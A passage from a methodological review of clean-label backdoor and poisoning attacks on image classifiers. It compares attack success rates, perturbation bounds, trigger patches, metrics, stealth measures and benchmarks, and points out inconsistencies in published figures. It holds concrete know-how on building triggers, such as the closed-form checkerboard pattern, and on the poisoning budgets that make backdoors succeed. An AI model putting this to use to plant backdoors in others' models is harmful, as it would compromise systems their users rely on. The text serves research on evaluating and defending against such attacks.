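| 100 | 49.76 | 10/255 | 55.75 |
| 250 | 72.48 | 12/255 | 63.31 |
| 400 | 81.44 | 14/255 | 78.03 |
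| 500 | 85.27 | 16/255 | 85.27 |

The paper gives 400 images as 0.6% of the training set, but 400 out of 50,000 is 0.8%. Halving the number of images from 500 to 250 lowered ASR by 13 points, while halving the bound lowered it by 48. On ImageNet, ASR fell by about the same amount either way, from 44.00% to 27.33% with half the images and to 28.00% with half the bound. Researchers therefore can't use a fixed ratio of extra images to make up for a tighter bound.

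A loose bound can make the trigger's design almost irrelevant. Yu and colleagues used a single pattern of random noise as the trigger and poisoned 1% of CIFAR-10, keeping the labels correct. The ASR rose from 12% at a bound of 16/255 to 99% at 32/255. The 12% is close to the 10% they treat as the floor because their test images include the target class.

A tighter bound can also reverse a ranking. When Schwarzschild and colleagues lowered the bound from 16/255 to 8/255, Label-Consistent fell from 86% to 10%, but Hidden Trigger only from 69% to 59%. (Their appendix states that the Hidden Trigger baseline already used 8/255, but the main text gives 16/255.)

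### Patch size and pattern

In the Hidden Trigger and Sleeper Agent attacks, the perturbation bound covers only the poisoned training images. At test time the attacker adds a full-strength patch, so the patch's size is a separate budget. Schwarzschild and colleagues varied the patch size for both of the backdoor attacks they tested.

| Patch | Label-Consistent (%) | Hidden Trigger (%) |
|---|---|---|
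| 3 × 3 | 86 | 20 |
| 5 × 5 | 97 | 33 |
| 8 × 8 | 100 | 69 |

The gap between the two attacks was 17 points in the original tests, which used a different patch size for each. With equal patch sizes, the gap is 66 points at 3 × 3 and 31 points at 8 × 8. Schwarzschild and colleagues conclude that comparisons of backdoor attacks need identical patch sizes.

Equal patch size may not be enough, because the pattern matters too. Swapping the two patch designs and resizing them to fit lowered Label-Consistent from 86% to 2%. Hidden Trigger scored 51% with the other design, but its baseline for this test is unclear. The printed loss of 8 points implies 59%, its score at 8/255. Sleeper Agent was less sensitive to the pattern. Souri and colleagues measured an ASR of 82.05% with a new randomly generated patch in each run, close to the 85.27% with their usual patch.

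"The same size" is also ambiguous when images differ in resolution. Sleeper Agent's 8 × 8 patch covers 6.25% of a CIFAR-10 image, while its 30 × 30 patch covers 1.79% of an ImageNet image. On ImageNet, enlarging the patch from 25 × 25 to 45 × 45 raised ASR from 38.00% to 50.50%. Keeping the smaller patch and loosening the training bound to 24/255 had about the same effect, raising ASR to 52.00%.

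### Trigger strength in training and at test time

Some attackers use a faint trigger in training and a stronger one at test time. In Narcissus, an attack by Zeng and colleagues, the attacker adds faint noise to the training images and triples it on test images. They argue that test images face less scrutiny because these often arrive online and must be classified immediately. In their CIFAR-10 comparison, they gave every attack 25 poisoned images, but the triggers differed greatly in strength.

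| Attack, with correct labels | Largest change in training (of 255) | Largest change at test time (of 255) | ASR (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden Trigger | 16 | 255 | 4.87 |
| Sleeper Agent | 16 | 255 | 6.00 |
| BadNets | 255 | 255 | 2.60 |
| Blended | 51 | 51 | 1.40 |
| Label-Consistent | 16 | 255 | 3.21 |
| Narcissus | 16 | 48 | 97.36 |

By this measure Narcissus won with the weakest trigger at test time, and no attack had a weaker one in training. But the table records only the largest change to any pixel, and the ranking of two triggers can reverse when the changes are summed over the whole image. On a 32 × 32 image, a full-strength 3 × 3 patch changes 9 pixels by at most 255 steps each, or 2,295 steps in total for each colour channel. Noise of 48 steps on all 1,024 pixels can total up to 49,152 steps per channel, about 21 times as much.

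The same attack can have different strengths in two comparisons. *Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation* runs Narcissus at 8/255 in training and doubles the trigger to 16/255 at test time, which is a third of the test strength that Zeng and colleagues used.

### One limit for every attack

Yu and colleagues tried to remove these differences by limiting every trigger to 16/255, both in training and at test time. They tested seven older clean-label attacks and their own on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, poisoning 1% of the training set, and then tested each attack again in its own setting. Among these attacks, Reflection uses the reflection of another picture as its trigger, Invisible Poison turns an ordinary trigger into faint noise, and Image-specific generates a different trigger for each image.

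| Attack | ASR at 16/255 (%) | ASR in its own setting (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label-Consistent | 23 | 96 | 73 |
| Narcissus | 50 | 92 | 42 |
| Reflection | 54 | 90 | 36 |
| Invisible Poison | 73 | 98 | 25 |
| Hidden Trigger | 75 | 95 | 20 |
| Sleeper Agent | 61 | 71 | 10 |
| Image-specific | 70 | 70 | 0 |
| New attack | 93 | 93 | 0 |

In their own settings, Invisible Poison, Label-Consistent and Hidden Trigger all scored higher than the new attack. Under the common limit of 16/255, the new attack led all the others by at least 18 points. Its own score didn't change because it already used that limit.

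The choice of limit also affects how large that lead looks. At 8/255 no attack exceeded 33%, and the new attack was only four points ahead of Sleeper Agent. At 32/255 every attack except Label-Consistent scored between 92% and 99%. Of the three limits that Yu and colleagues tested, only 16/255 separated the attacks clearly. (Their longer table gives Sleeper Agent 70% at this limit, not 61%. The lower figure matches its VGG-16 score, so it may be a copying error.)

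To impose the limit on a patch, Yu and colleagues had to turn it into something else. For an image $x$ with an original trigger $t_0$, they searched for a faint replacement

$$t' = \arg\min_{\lVert t\rVert_\infty \le \epsilon} \lVert F(x+t) - F(x+t_0)\rVert,$$

where $F$ gives the image's features in a separate network. To compensate for the lost strength, they let $t'$ cover the whole image. The result affects that network much as the patch did, but it no longer has the patch's shape or position.

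Souri and colleagues instead faded the trigger of the Label-Consistent attack, which they describe as originally having no such bound. They lowered its opacity until no pixel in the poisoned images changed by more than 16 steps. A patch of opacity $a$ can change a pixel by up to $255a$ steps, so a white patch on a black background has to be about 94% transparent. The faded patch keeps its shape and position but gives the network much less to learn from.

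The faded version scored 2.78% on ResNet-18 and the compressed one 23%, though the two experiments differed in other ways. Fading alone doesn't have to make the attack fail, because Schwarzschild and colleagues also kept the patched images within 16/255 and measured 86% without data augmentation. Both low scores come from adaptations, so neither is the score of the attack Turner and colleagues designed.

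Attack success rates can differ widely even when the bound and the number of poisoned images match. At 16/255 with 1% of CIFAR-10 poisoned, Souri and colleagues measured 3.50% for Hidden Trigger on ResNet-18, while Yu and colleagues measured 75% with a stricter limit at test time. Letting the trigger cover the whole image may have raised the second figure, but this is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because Yu and colleagues also report 95% for the attack in its own setting.

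### For and against a common bound

Without a common bound, readers can't tell whether an attack does better because of its method or because it makes larger changes, and the random-noise result shows how much a larger change can do. A bound also helps support the claim that an attack is clean-label. Schwarzschild and colleagues add that the original Convex Polytope paper compared its attack, which obeyed a bound, with a version of Feature Collision that only penalized large changes, so the two had never been compared under the same constraint.

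The main objection is that the bound measures the largest change to a single pixel, which is a poor guide to what people notice. The bound suits attacks that use whole-image noise and handicaps those that use patches. Some attacks don't fit it at all, such as those that edit a visible attribute of the person or object in the picture. At test time, a bound can also exclude the situation an attack was designed for. Souri and colleagues chose a patch because an attacker could easily add one to real-world data after the model is in use, but nobody could add noise of 16/255 across a whole photograph that way.

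These objections matter more for test images than for training images. A clean-label attacker has to get the training images past a person, so a bound on those images at least approximates a requirement of the attack. At test time there may be no inspection, and the right limit depends on how the attacker delivers the trigger.

### Data and computing time

Attacks with equal triggers and equal numbers of poisoned images can still differ in the computation and data needed to prepare them. In *Checkerboard*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) classify clean-label attacks by three properties. A learning-free attack needs no surrogate training or step-by-step optimisation, a data-free attack needs no images to design the trigger, and a closed-form attack uses a formula for its trigger.

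| Attack | Learning-free | Data-free | Closed-form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label-Consistent, Hidden Trigger, Sleeper Agent, Narcissus, Invisible Poison, GenBound, Hybrid, COMBAT | No | No | No |
| BAAT | No | Yes | No |
| SIG | Yes | Yes | No |
| Checkerboard | Yes | Yes | Yes |

GenBound is the attack of Yu and colleagues, and SIG adds a fixed wave pattern to images. "Data-free" means only that the attacker can design the trigger without data, since every attacker here still needs target-class images to poison. A data-free attack can still require other resources, such as the pretrained image editor that BAAT uses to change image attributes.

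The Checkerboard attacker makes alternate pixels slightly lighter and darker, like the squares of a chessboard. Neighbouring pixels in photographs are usually similar, so a pattern in which all neighbours differ stands out. If $g_i$ is the trigger's value at pixel $i$, between $-1$ and $1$, the main part of what Yang and colleagues maximise is

$$\sum_{\text{neighbours } i,j} (g_i - g_j)^2.$$

No term can exceed 4, and the pattern $g_{u,v} = (-1)^{u+v}$, for row $u$ and column $v$, reaches 4 for every pair. The attacker can therefore write down the trigger without a network or any data. With 20 poisoned CIFAR-10 images and a bound of 10/255, this trigger reached an attack success rate (ASR) of 95.72%.

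Even when an attack uses a low-budget trigger, its other budgets still matter. On 100 ImageNet classes, Yang and colleagues needed to poison 520 images, 0.4% of the training set but 40% of the target class, to reach an ASR of 83.76%. With 460 images, ASR was only 59.23%. A stronger trigger at test time could also make up for a faint one in training. On CIFAR-10, a training trigger of 4/255 gave an ASR of 37.47% at the same test strength and 95.92% when they raised the test trigger to 10/255.

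Preparation times vary far more than the other budgets. Yang and colleagues measured under 0.1 seconds for Checkerboard and SIG, and generally between 1,000 and 100,000 seconds for optimisation-heavy attacks, including Label-Consistent, Sleeper Agent and Narcissus. Yu and colleagues timed their attack at over seven hours to prepare 500 poisoned CIFAR-10 images, compared with two hours to train the victim. Extra computation can raise the ASR, up to a point. Retraining Sleeper Agent's surrogate four times instead of twice raised its ASR from 70.66% to 85.27%, but eight rounds raised it only to 86.48%.

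To match attackers' budgets, researchers have to decide which surrogate model each attacker gets. Yu and colleagues gave most of the older attacks a small VGG network on CIFAR-10, although the victim was a ResNet-18. Yang and colleagues gave attacks that need a surrogate the same architecture as the victim, a ResNet-18, which favoured the baselines. Even so, under the 20-image budget and the 10/255 bound, Narcissus had an attack success rate of 0.53%, or 0.97% with a test trigger 1.5 times as strong. Zeng and colleagues had measured 97.36% with 25 images, a bound of 16/255 and a test trigger three times as strong. The smaller budgets may account for much of that difference, but the implementations may also have differed.

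The budget behind a score can also be lost when another paper repeats the score. In an appendix, Yang and colleagues list CIFAR-10 scores with 500 poisoned images, described as each attack's published setting. They include 23.12% for Label-Consistent, 50.1% for Narcissus, 61.3% for Sleeper Agent and 73.1% for Invisible Poison. Rounded to the nearest percentage point, all four match the scores Yu and colleagues reported under the common 16/255 limit. In the attacks' own settings, Yu and colleagues reported 96%, 92%, 71% and 98%, respectively.

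## What attack success and benign accuracy count

Two researchers could test the same backdoored network with the same trigger and report attack success rates of 100% and 11%, because papers count successes over different sets of test images. Papers define benign accuracy more consistently, but it is an average over all classes, so it can stay high even when accuracy on one class falls sharply.

### Which test images count

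Take a one-to-one attack and a test set with $K$ classes of equal size. Let $s$ be the share of triggered source-class images that the network assigns to the target class, and $r$ the same share for the remaining non-target classes. Over all non-target classes together, the rate is

$$\mathrm{ASR}_{\text{all}} = \frac{s + (K-2)\,r}{K-1}.$$

With ten classes of equal size, an attack that always works on its source class and never on any other has an attack success rate of 100% on the source class and 11.1% over all nine non-target classes.

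Including images of the target class raises the score of a weak attack. If the network still recognises a share $q$ of those images when they carry the trigger, the rate becomes

$$\mathrm{ASR}_{\text{incl}} = \frac{(K-1)\,\mathrm{ASR}_{\text{all}} + q}{K}.$$

If the test images include the target class, a trigger that does nothing can have an attack success rate (ASR) of almost 10% with ten classes, but at most 0.5% with 200. Li and colleagues don't state whether they included the target class when they tested ISSBA. They probably left it out, because they list an ASR of 0.0% for a cleanly trained ImageNet network, and including it would have given about 0.4%.

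Zeng and colleagues used two denominators for attack success in one table comparing Narcissus with older attacks on CIFAR-10. They measured Hidden Trigger (4.87%) and Sleeper Agent (6.00%) on the source class only, because they regard both as one-to-one attacks, and every other attack on all non-target classes. If those two attacks had no effect outside the source class, their success rate on the other eight non-target classes would be the 0.44% listed for a clean network. Over all non-target classes they would then score about 0.9% and 1.1%, which would put them below the clean-label versions of BadNets (2.60%) and Blended (1.40%) instead of above them. Narcissus, at 97.36%, has the highest score under either rule.

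By contrast, in *Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation* (February 2026), Xiang and colleagues kept Sleeper Agent as a single-source attack but changed its code to compute ASR over all non-target classes. This keeps the maximum score low. The table shows that maximum for an attack that always succeeds on its source class and never on any other, assuming test classes of equal size.

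| Data | Classes | Ceiling for a strictly one-to-one attack (%) | Sleeper Agent's ASR (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-S | 10 | 11.1 | 10.41 |
| ImageNet-10-S | 10 | 11.1 | 5.56 |
| CelebA-S | 8 | 14.3 | 7.23 |
| Pets | 37 | 2.8 | 1.68 |
| Caltech-101 | 102 | 1.0 | 0.13 |
| Cars | 196 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

Sleeper Agent's 10.41% on CIFAR-10-S could mean that it succeeded on 94% of source-class images, or that a weak network trained on 1,000 pictures made ordinary mistakes. We can't tell which without the source-class score. Xiang and colleagues' main result doesn't depend on this, because their average lead of 46.43 points is over Narcissus, the best older attack, which is an all-to-one attack.

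Rescoring an attack over more source classes is different from redesigning it for them. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* reports 69.3% attack success for its single-source attack and 30.7% for its all-to-one version. If the single-source attack had only been rescored over all 19 non-target classes, and it had no effect on the other 18, its success rate would have been 3.6%.

### Accuracy on patched images

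For most of their experiments, Saha and colleagues reported a classifier's accuracy on patched source images instead of attack success rate (ASR). They trained the classifier to separate only the source and target classes. Its accuracy was 43.7% on ImageNet, compared with 98.7% for a cleanly trained classifier, and 18.2% on CIFAR-10. Lower accuracy means a more successful attack, so copying 18.2% into a column of ASRs would make one of the attack's best results look like one of its worst.

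Subtracting the figures from 100% makes a higher number mean a more successful attack, and gives 56.3% for ImageNet and 81.8% for CIFAR-10. These results still aren't comparable with an ASR measured on more classes, because a network guessing at random assigns half of all images to the target class when there are two classes, but only 5% when there are 20. With 400 poisoned images, the figure was 78.6% in the two-class task and 69.3% in the 20-class one, but the training sets also differed in size.

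In a two-class task, anything that makes the source object hard to recognise can look like a successful backdoor. When Saha and colleagues enlarged the patch from 30 × 30 to 60 × 60 pixels, accuracy on patched images fell from 43.7% to 11.8%. They suggest that a bigger patch may cover the object in some positions. Testing a clean network on images with the 60 × 60 patch would separate that effect from the backdoor, but they report no such result at that size.

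### Triggers that work without a backdoor

Testing the trigger on a clean network matters most when the attacker has optimised the trigger, because an optimised trigger may fool a network that nobody has poisoned.

Let $\mathrm{ASR}_0$ be the success rate of the same trigger, at the same strength, on a clean network with the victim's architecture. The difference

$$\mathrm{ASR} - \mathrm{ASR}_0$$

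is then what the poisoning added. If a trigger succeeds on 90% of images with the backdoor and 30% without it, the poisoned data account for 60 points. The surrogate is the wrong network for this test, because the attacker fitted the trigger to it.

A comparison at equal poisoning rates is supposed to show how much each attacker gains from the poisoned images. An attacker could get the 30 points that need no poisoning without any access to the training data. Someone defending a deployed system still has reason to worry about the full 90%, and an attacker might not care why a trigger works.

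Few of the papers discussed so far report this control clearly. Yin and colleagues report it for their optimised noise, and Saha and colleagues report it for their standard patch (the 98.7% accuracy above).

Zeng and colleagues give ASRs for clean networks of 0.44% on CIFAR-10, 0.00% on PubFig and 0.13% on Tiny-ImageNet, but don't name the trigger. The numbers look like those of a network tested with no trigger. Their clean CIFAR-10 network misclassified 4.41% of test images. If those errors were spread evenly over the nine wrong classes, 0.49% of the other classes' images would be put in the target class. The same calculation for Tiny-ImageNet gives 0.18%. The 0.44% also reappears in a later table that compares different triggers. That figure therefore doesn't show whether the Narcissus trigger, at three times its training strength, would fool a clean network.

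The video attack in *Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks on Video Recognition Models* also needs this control, but Zhao and colleagues report no ASR for the clean network on which they optimised the patch. Replacing a fixed patch with the optimised one, with no other changes to the poisoned videos, raised ASR on UCF-101 from 0% to 61.1%. This shows that the pattern matters a great deal, but not whether it works through the poisoned data or would also fool a clean network.

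Two of their other results suggest opposite answers to whether the trigger patch works without poisoning. When they poisoned every video of the target class, ASR fell to nearly 0%, so the patch alone did not fool that network. A clean network might behave differently, though, because Zhao and colleagues suspect this one had learned almost nothing of the class's normal appearance. They also report an ASR of 68.1% with 0.001% of the data poisoned. UCF-101 has about 13,000 clips, so 0.001% is roughly a tenth of one video. This may be a misprint, but taken literally it would mean that the trigger works without any poisoning.

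Li and colleagues adapted this trigger for the ISSBA appendix, where they call it a targeted universal adversarial perturbation. They don't report a clean-network ASR for it or for the adapted Hidden Trigger attack. The poisoning very likely created a backdoor, since even a plain white square reached 99.7% in their main experiment. But without the clean-network ASR, no one can work out how much of the perturbation's 99.9% depends on the backdoor.

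### Sampling error and the ceiling at 100%

The two adapted attacks and ISSBA had benign accuracies of 84.4%, 85.5% and 85.5% in that appendix, and ASRs of 99.8%, 99.9% and 99.5%. Li and colleagues used 10,000 test images, 50 from each class. For two shares $p_1$ and $p_2$, each measured on its own sample of $n$ images, the standard error of the difference is

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)}{n} + \frac{p_2(1-p_2)}{n}}.$$

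The standard error of the difference between benign accuracies of 84.4% and 85.5% is 0.51 percentage points. The 1.1-point gap is about two standard errors, which is borderline evidence of a real difference.

The formula probably overstates the noise, because both networks classified the same images. Images that both get right or both get wrong don't affect the difference in accuracy. If there were 1,000 images that only one of the two networks got right, the standard error would be about 0.32 points and the gap would be about three and a half standard errors. Li and colleagues don't report that count, so readers can't run this stricter test from the published numbers.

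The ASR gap between 99.9% and 99.5% looks smaller but is statistically clearer. It amounts to about 10 failures against 50 over the 9,950 test images outside the target class. The standard error of the difference is 0.08 points, so a gap of 0.4 points is about five standard errors. Sampling error shrinks so much near 100% that a difference of 40 images looks decisive.

That calculation compares two particular trained networks, but a comparison of attacks has to allow for retraining, because random starting weights and the order of the training images can change both scores. ISSBA seems fairly steady, since both its scores stayed within 0.2 points when Li and colleagues changed the target class, but the adapted attacks have no such test.

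Some attacks vary much more than others across random seeds. In *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints*, Tajalli, Berendsen and colleagues (2026) trained four attacks on CIFAR-10 with five seeds each, at a poisoning rate of 5%. Attack success rate (ASR) and benign accuracy both varied by less than 0.5 points for BadNets, Blended and BppAttack, which reduces the number of colour shades in an image. WaNet's ASR ranged from 63.6% to 99.8%. A single run could make WaNet look excellent or mediocre, and even for the other three attacks, a gap of 0.4 points could come from the seed.

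The choice of classes often matters more than either kind of noise. Saha and colleagues averaged over ten pairs of source and target classes and reported spreads of ±14.8 points around the 69.3% for one source class and ±6.3 points around the 30.7% for any class. If the ± values are standard deviations, the 69.3% average is uncertain by 4.7 points, and a researcher who tried a single pair could easily have got 55% or 84%. In their comparison with BadNets at 100 poisoned images, accuracy on patched images was 43.7% for their attack and 42.4% for BadNets, a gap of 1.3 points that is tiny beside the spreads of 15 and 17 points.

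Zhao and colleagues report an attack success rate (ASR) of 82.2% for their video attack, using one target class, the first in alphabetical order. They also tried nine others, and ASR ranged from 70.2% to 91.3%. The average of all ten is 82.1%, so the first class happened to be typical.

### What average accuracy hides

A clean-label attacker alters only images of the target class, so most of the loss in accuracy on clean images should occur in that class. Zeng and colleagues therefore report accuracy on clean target-class images separately. On CIFAR-10, the Label-Consistent attack and the clean-label versions of BadNets and Blended all exceeded 90% ASR once the attacker had poisoned 70% of the target class. At that poisoning rate, accuracy on the target class had dropped from 94% to around 85%, while every other class stayed above 89%. A user who compared accuracy across classes would notice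 a problem with one of them.

Benign accuracy would hardly show it. If one class out of $K$ loses $d$ points and the rest lose nothing, average accuracy falls by

$$\Delta\mathrm{BA} = \frac{d}{K}.$$

A nine-point drop in accuracy on one class lowers BA by 0.9 points with ten classes and by 0.045 points with 200. In the ISSBA experiments, a network that misclassified every target-class image would lose only about 0.4 points of BA, less than the gap between the adapted Hidden Trigger attack and ISSBA. The same problem affects the claim by Zhao and colleagues that their attack caused no obvious drop in test accuracy, because with 101 classes a network could fail completely on the target class and lose only about one point.

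Target-class accuracy is also imprecise because it is measured on few images. Each class in the CIFAR-10 test set has 1,000 images, so at 94% accuracy the standard error is about 0.8 points. Zeng and colleagues measured 92.26% for clean-label BadNets with 25 poisoned images and 93.60% for clean training, a difference within sampling error. Their PubFig scores include 96.87% and 93.75%, which match 31 and 30 correct answers out of 32, so a three-point drop there corresponds to one more misclassified photograph.

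Researchers also have to train the clean reference network by the same recipe as the backdoored one. Xiang and colleagues trained some networks with added synthetic images and others without, so they compared each backdoored network with a clean one trained on the same kind of data. Suppose synthetic images raise a clean network's accuracy from 60% to 70%, and a backdoored network trained with them reaches 66%. Comparing it with the clean network trained without them would suggest a six-point gain, even though the attack lowered accuracy by four points.

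Even with matched references, some accuracy differences are hard to attribute to the attack. For Refool, which uses reflections as triggers, the difference on a small set of faces was −10.33 points without synthetic images and +12.36 with them. Such large differences in opposite directions suggest that networks trained on a few hundred pictures are unstable.

Matching the recipe is harder when the attacker also controls training. In the tests by Tajalli and colleagues, Grond had a BA of 74.7% on CIFAR-100, 1.4 points above the benign network. The Grond attacker replaces some weights during training, which may slightly improve the training. A fairer reference would be a network trained with the same weight replacement but no poisoned images.

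### Stealth, which neither score measures

An attack can have perfect ASR and BA and still be easy to find. Papers usually support a claim of stealth by measuring how much the trigger changes the picture. The PSNR values in the ISSBA paper come from

$$\mathrm{PSNR} = 10 \log_{10} \frac{255^2}{\mathrm{MSE}},$$

where MSE is the average squared change over all pixels. Because of the averaging, very different triggers can get similar values. BadNets scored 25.6 and ISSBA 27.2. Working backwards, BadNets changed the pixels under its square by roughly 150 steps and left over 99% of the picture alone, while ISSBA changed pixels all over the picture by about 11 steps. The largest pixel change, 236 steps against 83, separates the two more clearly.

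Xiang and colleagues tested visibility directly by asking 20 people to pick out the one poisoned picture in each group of five. The participants chose wrongly 80.2% of the time, and random guessing would be wrong 80% of the time. This is better evidence than PSNR that people can't spot the poisoned images. But the researchers tested only their own attack this way, so the result doesn't show that their attack is harder to see than the older attacks.

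A trigger that people can't see may still leave traces inside the network. In *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints* (October 2026), Tajalli and colleagues looked for traces in the input, the features and the parameters. They measured how much the trigger changes the image and whether the network's features separate triggered images from clean ones. They also looked for channels (the filters of a convolutional layer) that respond unusually strongly to the trigger or have an unusually large influence on the output.

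One of their parameter measures has a clean-network control built in. For each channel $j$, it starts from the ratio

$$R_j = \frac{\text{change caused by the trigger in the backdoored network}}{\text{change caused by the trigger in a clean network}}$$

and multiplies it by an estimate of the channel's influence. A large trigger disturbs any network, and dividing by the clean network's response removes much of that effect.

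Tajalli and colleagues ran ten attacks on four data sets, mostly at two poisoning rates, which produced 76 backdoored ResNet-18 networks. They also ran smaller checks on VGG-16 and a vision transformer. For each measure, they ranked the networks within each data set from 0 (smallest trace) to 1 (largest) and averaged the ranks.

| Attack | What the attacker controls | Input | Features | Parameters |
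|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | Data | 0.37 | 0.70 | 0.69 |
| Blended | Data | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.45 |
| WaNet | Training | 0.31 | 0.56 | 0.69 |
| BppAttack | Training | 0.15 | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| Adap-Patch | Data | 0.57 | 0.23 | 0.52 |
| Adap-Blend | Data | 0.69 | 0.34 | 0.40 |
| Narcissus | Data | 0.89 | 0.37 | 0.38 |
| Grond | Training | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.19 |
| DFST | Training | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.52 |
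| DFBA | Trained network | 0.27 | 1.00 | 0.91 |

Adap-Patch and Adap-Blend are designed to keep the features of poisoned images close to those of clean ones, DFST uses a style filter as its trigger, and DFBA edits a finished network without any training data. No attack leaves the smallest trace in all three of the images, features and parameters. BppAttack changes images least but is among the most conspicuous in the parameters. Narcissus has the largest input trace, partly because its trigger is three times as strong at test time. On CIFAR-10, its PSNR was 24.2 for the poisoned training images and 14.9 for the test images. A paper could accurately report either figure, but the two would give very different impressions.

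Tajalli and colleagues checked whether the measures agree by computing rank correlations, where 1 means that two measures order the networks identically and −1 means that they order them in reverse. Within data sets, the average correlation was 0.69 between two input measures, −0.09 between an input and a feature measure, and −0.28 between an input and a parameter measure. The negative values are weak evidence that hiding a trigger from the eye makes it more visible inside the network. With all data sets pooled, the input–parameter correlation was −0.24, with a 95% interval from −0.41 to 0.07. The evidence is much stronger that measures from the same place agree better than measures from different places. The difference in average correlation was 0.50, with an interval from 0.28 to 0.62.

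A low trace can also mean that the attack failed, because a network that never learned a backdoor contains little trace of one. BppAttack, for example, had an ASR of only 4.72% on Tiny-ImageNet at the lower poisoning rate. Tajalli and colleagues therefore repeated the rankings without the 15 networks whose ASR was below 60%, and the same attack still had the smallest trace in each place. Raising the cut-off to 80% left only one network each for Adap-Patch and Grond, which had the smallest traces in features and parameters respectively. The researchers retrained both attacks 14 more times in those settings. On two of the measures for each attack, every run still had a smaller trace than all 28 networks trained with BadNets, Blended, WaNet and BppAttack.

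The table is a poor basis for ranking the attacks overall, as Tajalli and colleagues warn, because some attackers control training and others only supply images. ISSBA isn't among the ten attacks, so its claim to stealth still depends on how its images look and on the defences that Li and colleagues tried.

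## Shared benchmarks, re-implementation and tuning

A shared benchmark runs every attack on the same data split and set of networks, with the same training procedure and attacker budget. Anyone with a new attack can run the same test and add a row to the table. But most of the older attacks originally used other settings, so nearly every row is an adapted baseline, and the organisers have to decide how to adapt each attack.

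### The rules of one benchmark

Schwarzschild and colleagues built a benchmark after tests that varied one setting at a time showed how much the settings matter. They choose the images to attack and the images to poison at random with a fixed seed, so every attack is tested on the same selections. Poisoning may change each pixel by at most 8/255, and a backdoor attacker may use any 5 × 5 patch. The victim trains with SGD and augments the data with random crops and flips. The benchmark includes two ways of training on CIFAR-10.

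| | Transfer learning | Training from scratch |
|---|---|---|
| What the victim trains | Last layer of a network pretrained on CIFAR-100 | The whole network |
| Training images | 2,500 | 50,000 |
| Poisoned images | 25 | 500 |
| Network the attacker holds | ResNet-18 | ResNet-18 |
| Victim networks | The same ResNet-18 (white-box), or VGG11 and MobileNetV2 (black-box) | ResNet-18, VGG11 and MobileNetV2, averaged |

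The benchmark also covers Tiny-ImageNet, with 250 poisoned images, and adds two newer triggerless attacks. Bullseye Polytope refines Convex Polytope for transfer learning. Witches' Brew matches gradients, as Sleeper Agent does, and was designed for victims who train from scratch. Each score is the share of trials that succeeded, usually out of 100 per network.

| Success rate (%) | CIFAR-10, white-box transfer | CIFAR-10, black-box transfer | CIFAR-10, from scratch | Tiny-ImageNet, white-box transfer | Tiny-ImageNet, black-box transfer | Tiny-ImageNet, from scratch |
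|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature Collision | 22.0 | 7.0 | 1.33 | 49.0 | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| Convex Polytope | 33.0 | 7.0 | 0.67 | 14.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Bullseye Polytope | 85.0 | 8.5 | 2.33 | 100.0 | 10.5 | 44.0 |
| Witches' Brew | – | – | 26.00 | – | – | 32.0 |
| Label-Consistent | 5.0 | 6.5 | 1.00 | 3.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Hidden Trigger | 10.0 | 9.5 | 2.67 | 3.0 | 0.5 | 0.0 |

### How far the order of attacks can be trusted

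On CIFAR-10, Bullseye Polytope leads by 52 points when the attacker has the victim's feature extractor. On unseen networks, it is one point behind Hidden Trigger. When the victim trains from scratch, both attacks nearly always fail, and Witches' Brew leads by 23 points. Schwarzschild and colleagues conclude that the attacks are hard to rank.

The large changes are real, but the small differences don't show that one attack is better than another. Each black-box score rests on 200 results, so the one-point gap between Hidden Trigger and Bullseye Polytope has a standard error of about 2.9 points. The 0.34-point gap between them in the from-scratch setting may come from an arithmetic error. Hidden Trigger succeeded in 0%, 4% and 1% of trials on the three networks. These average 1.67%, not the reported 2.67%, which would put Hidden Trigger below Bullseye Polytope.

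The benchmark's results also differ between the paper's main text, its appendix and its code page. In the appendix, Hidden Trigger has transfer scores of 2.0% and 4.0% on CIFAR-10 instead of 10.0% and 9.5%, which would make Bullseye Polytope the leader in the black-box test too. The code page lists 32.0% for Feature Collision in the black-box test on Tiny-ImageNet. The paper gives 2.0% twice, so the 32.0% is probably a typo, but a reader who used only the code page would think Feature Collision won that test by a wide margin.

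Even a correct ranking of attacks holds only for the poisoning budget the organisers chose. In the white-box test on CIFAR-10 with 25 poisoned images, Convex Polytope had a success rate of 33%, against 22% for Feature Collision. With 250 poisoned images, the size of one class in the fine-tuning set, Feature Collision led by 93% to 49%. Schwarzschild and colleagues chose 25 partly so that groups with little computing power could take part, and partly because they consider 25 out of 250 images per class a large budget in practice.

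Neither backdoor attack exceeds a 10% success rate in the main table. This was predictable for Label-Consistent, which had mostly failed in the one-factor tests under either the tighter bound or augmentation. The limit of one 5 × 5 patch also excludes the four-corner pattern that Turner and colleagues used to make the attack work with augmentation. The benchmark is a poor test of which backdoor attack is stronger because its rules stop both from working.

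### What the inventors of Bullseye Polytope made of it

Aghakhani, Meng and colleagues (2020), in *Bullseye Polytope*, started from a weakness in Convex Polytope. In that attack, nothing moves the chosen picture any deeper once the poisoned images just surround it in feature space. A victim with slightly different features may then place it outside. Bullseye Polytope instead puts the picture at the centre. For one surrogate with features $\phi$, a chosen picture $x_t$ and $k$ poisoned images $x_1, \dots, x_k$, the attacker minimises

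$$\frac{\left\lVert \phi(x_t) - \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\phi(x_j)\right\rVert^2}{\lVert \phi(x_t)\rVert^2}$$

within the perturbation bound.

Aghakhani and colleagues welcomed the white-box scores as independent confirmation that their attack was the strongest in transfer learning. They were more guarded about training from scratch, which they called much more challenging for attacks designed for transfer learning. They pointed out that Witches' Brew was built for training from scratch. So the 2.33% on CIFAR-10 is relevant to a user who trains from scratch, but it can't refute a claim about transfer learning.

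They also note that Bullseye Polytope beat Witches' Brew on Tiny-ImageNet, by 44% to 32%, when networks were trained from scratch. This is weak evidence, because the test had only 25 trials per attack to save computing time. The attacks succeeded 11 and 8 times, and the 12-point gap is smaller than its standard error of about 14 points.

### BackdoorBench

BackdoorBench, the benchmark of Wu and colleagues, is larger and covers only backdoors. The 2022 version has eight attacks and nine defences. Wu and colleagues planned to test each attack alone and against every defence, at five poisoning rates from 0.1% to 10%, on four data sets and five networks. That makes up to

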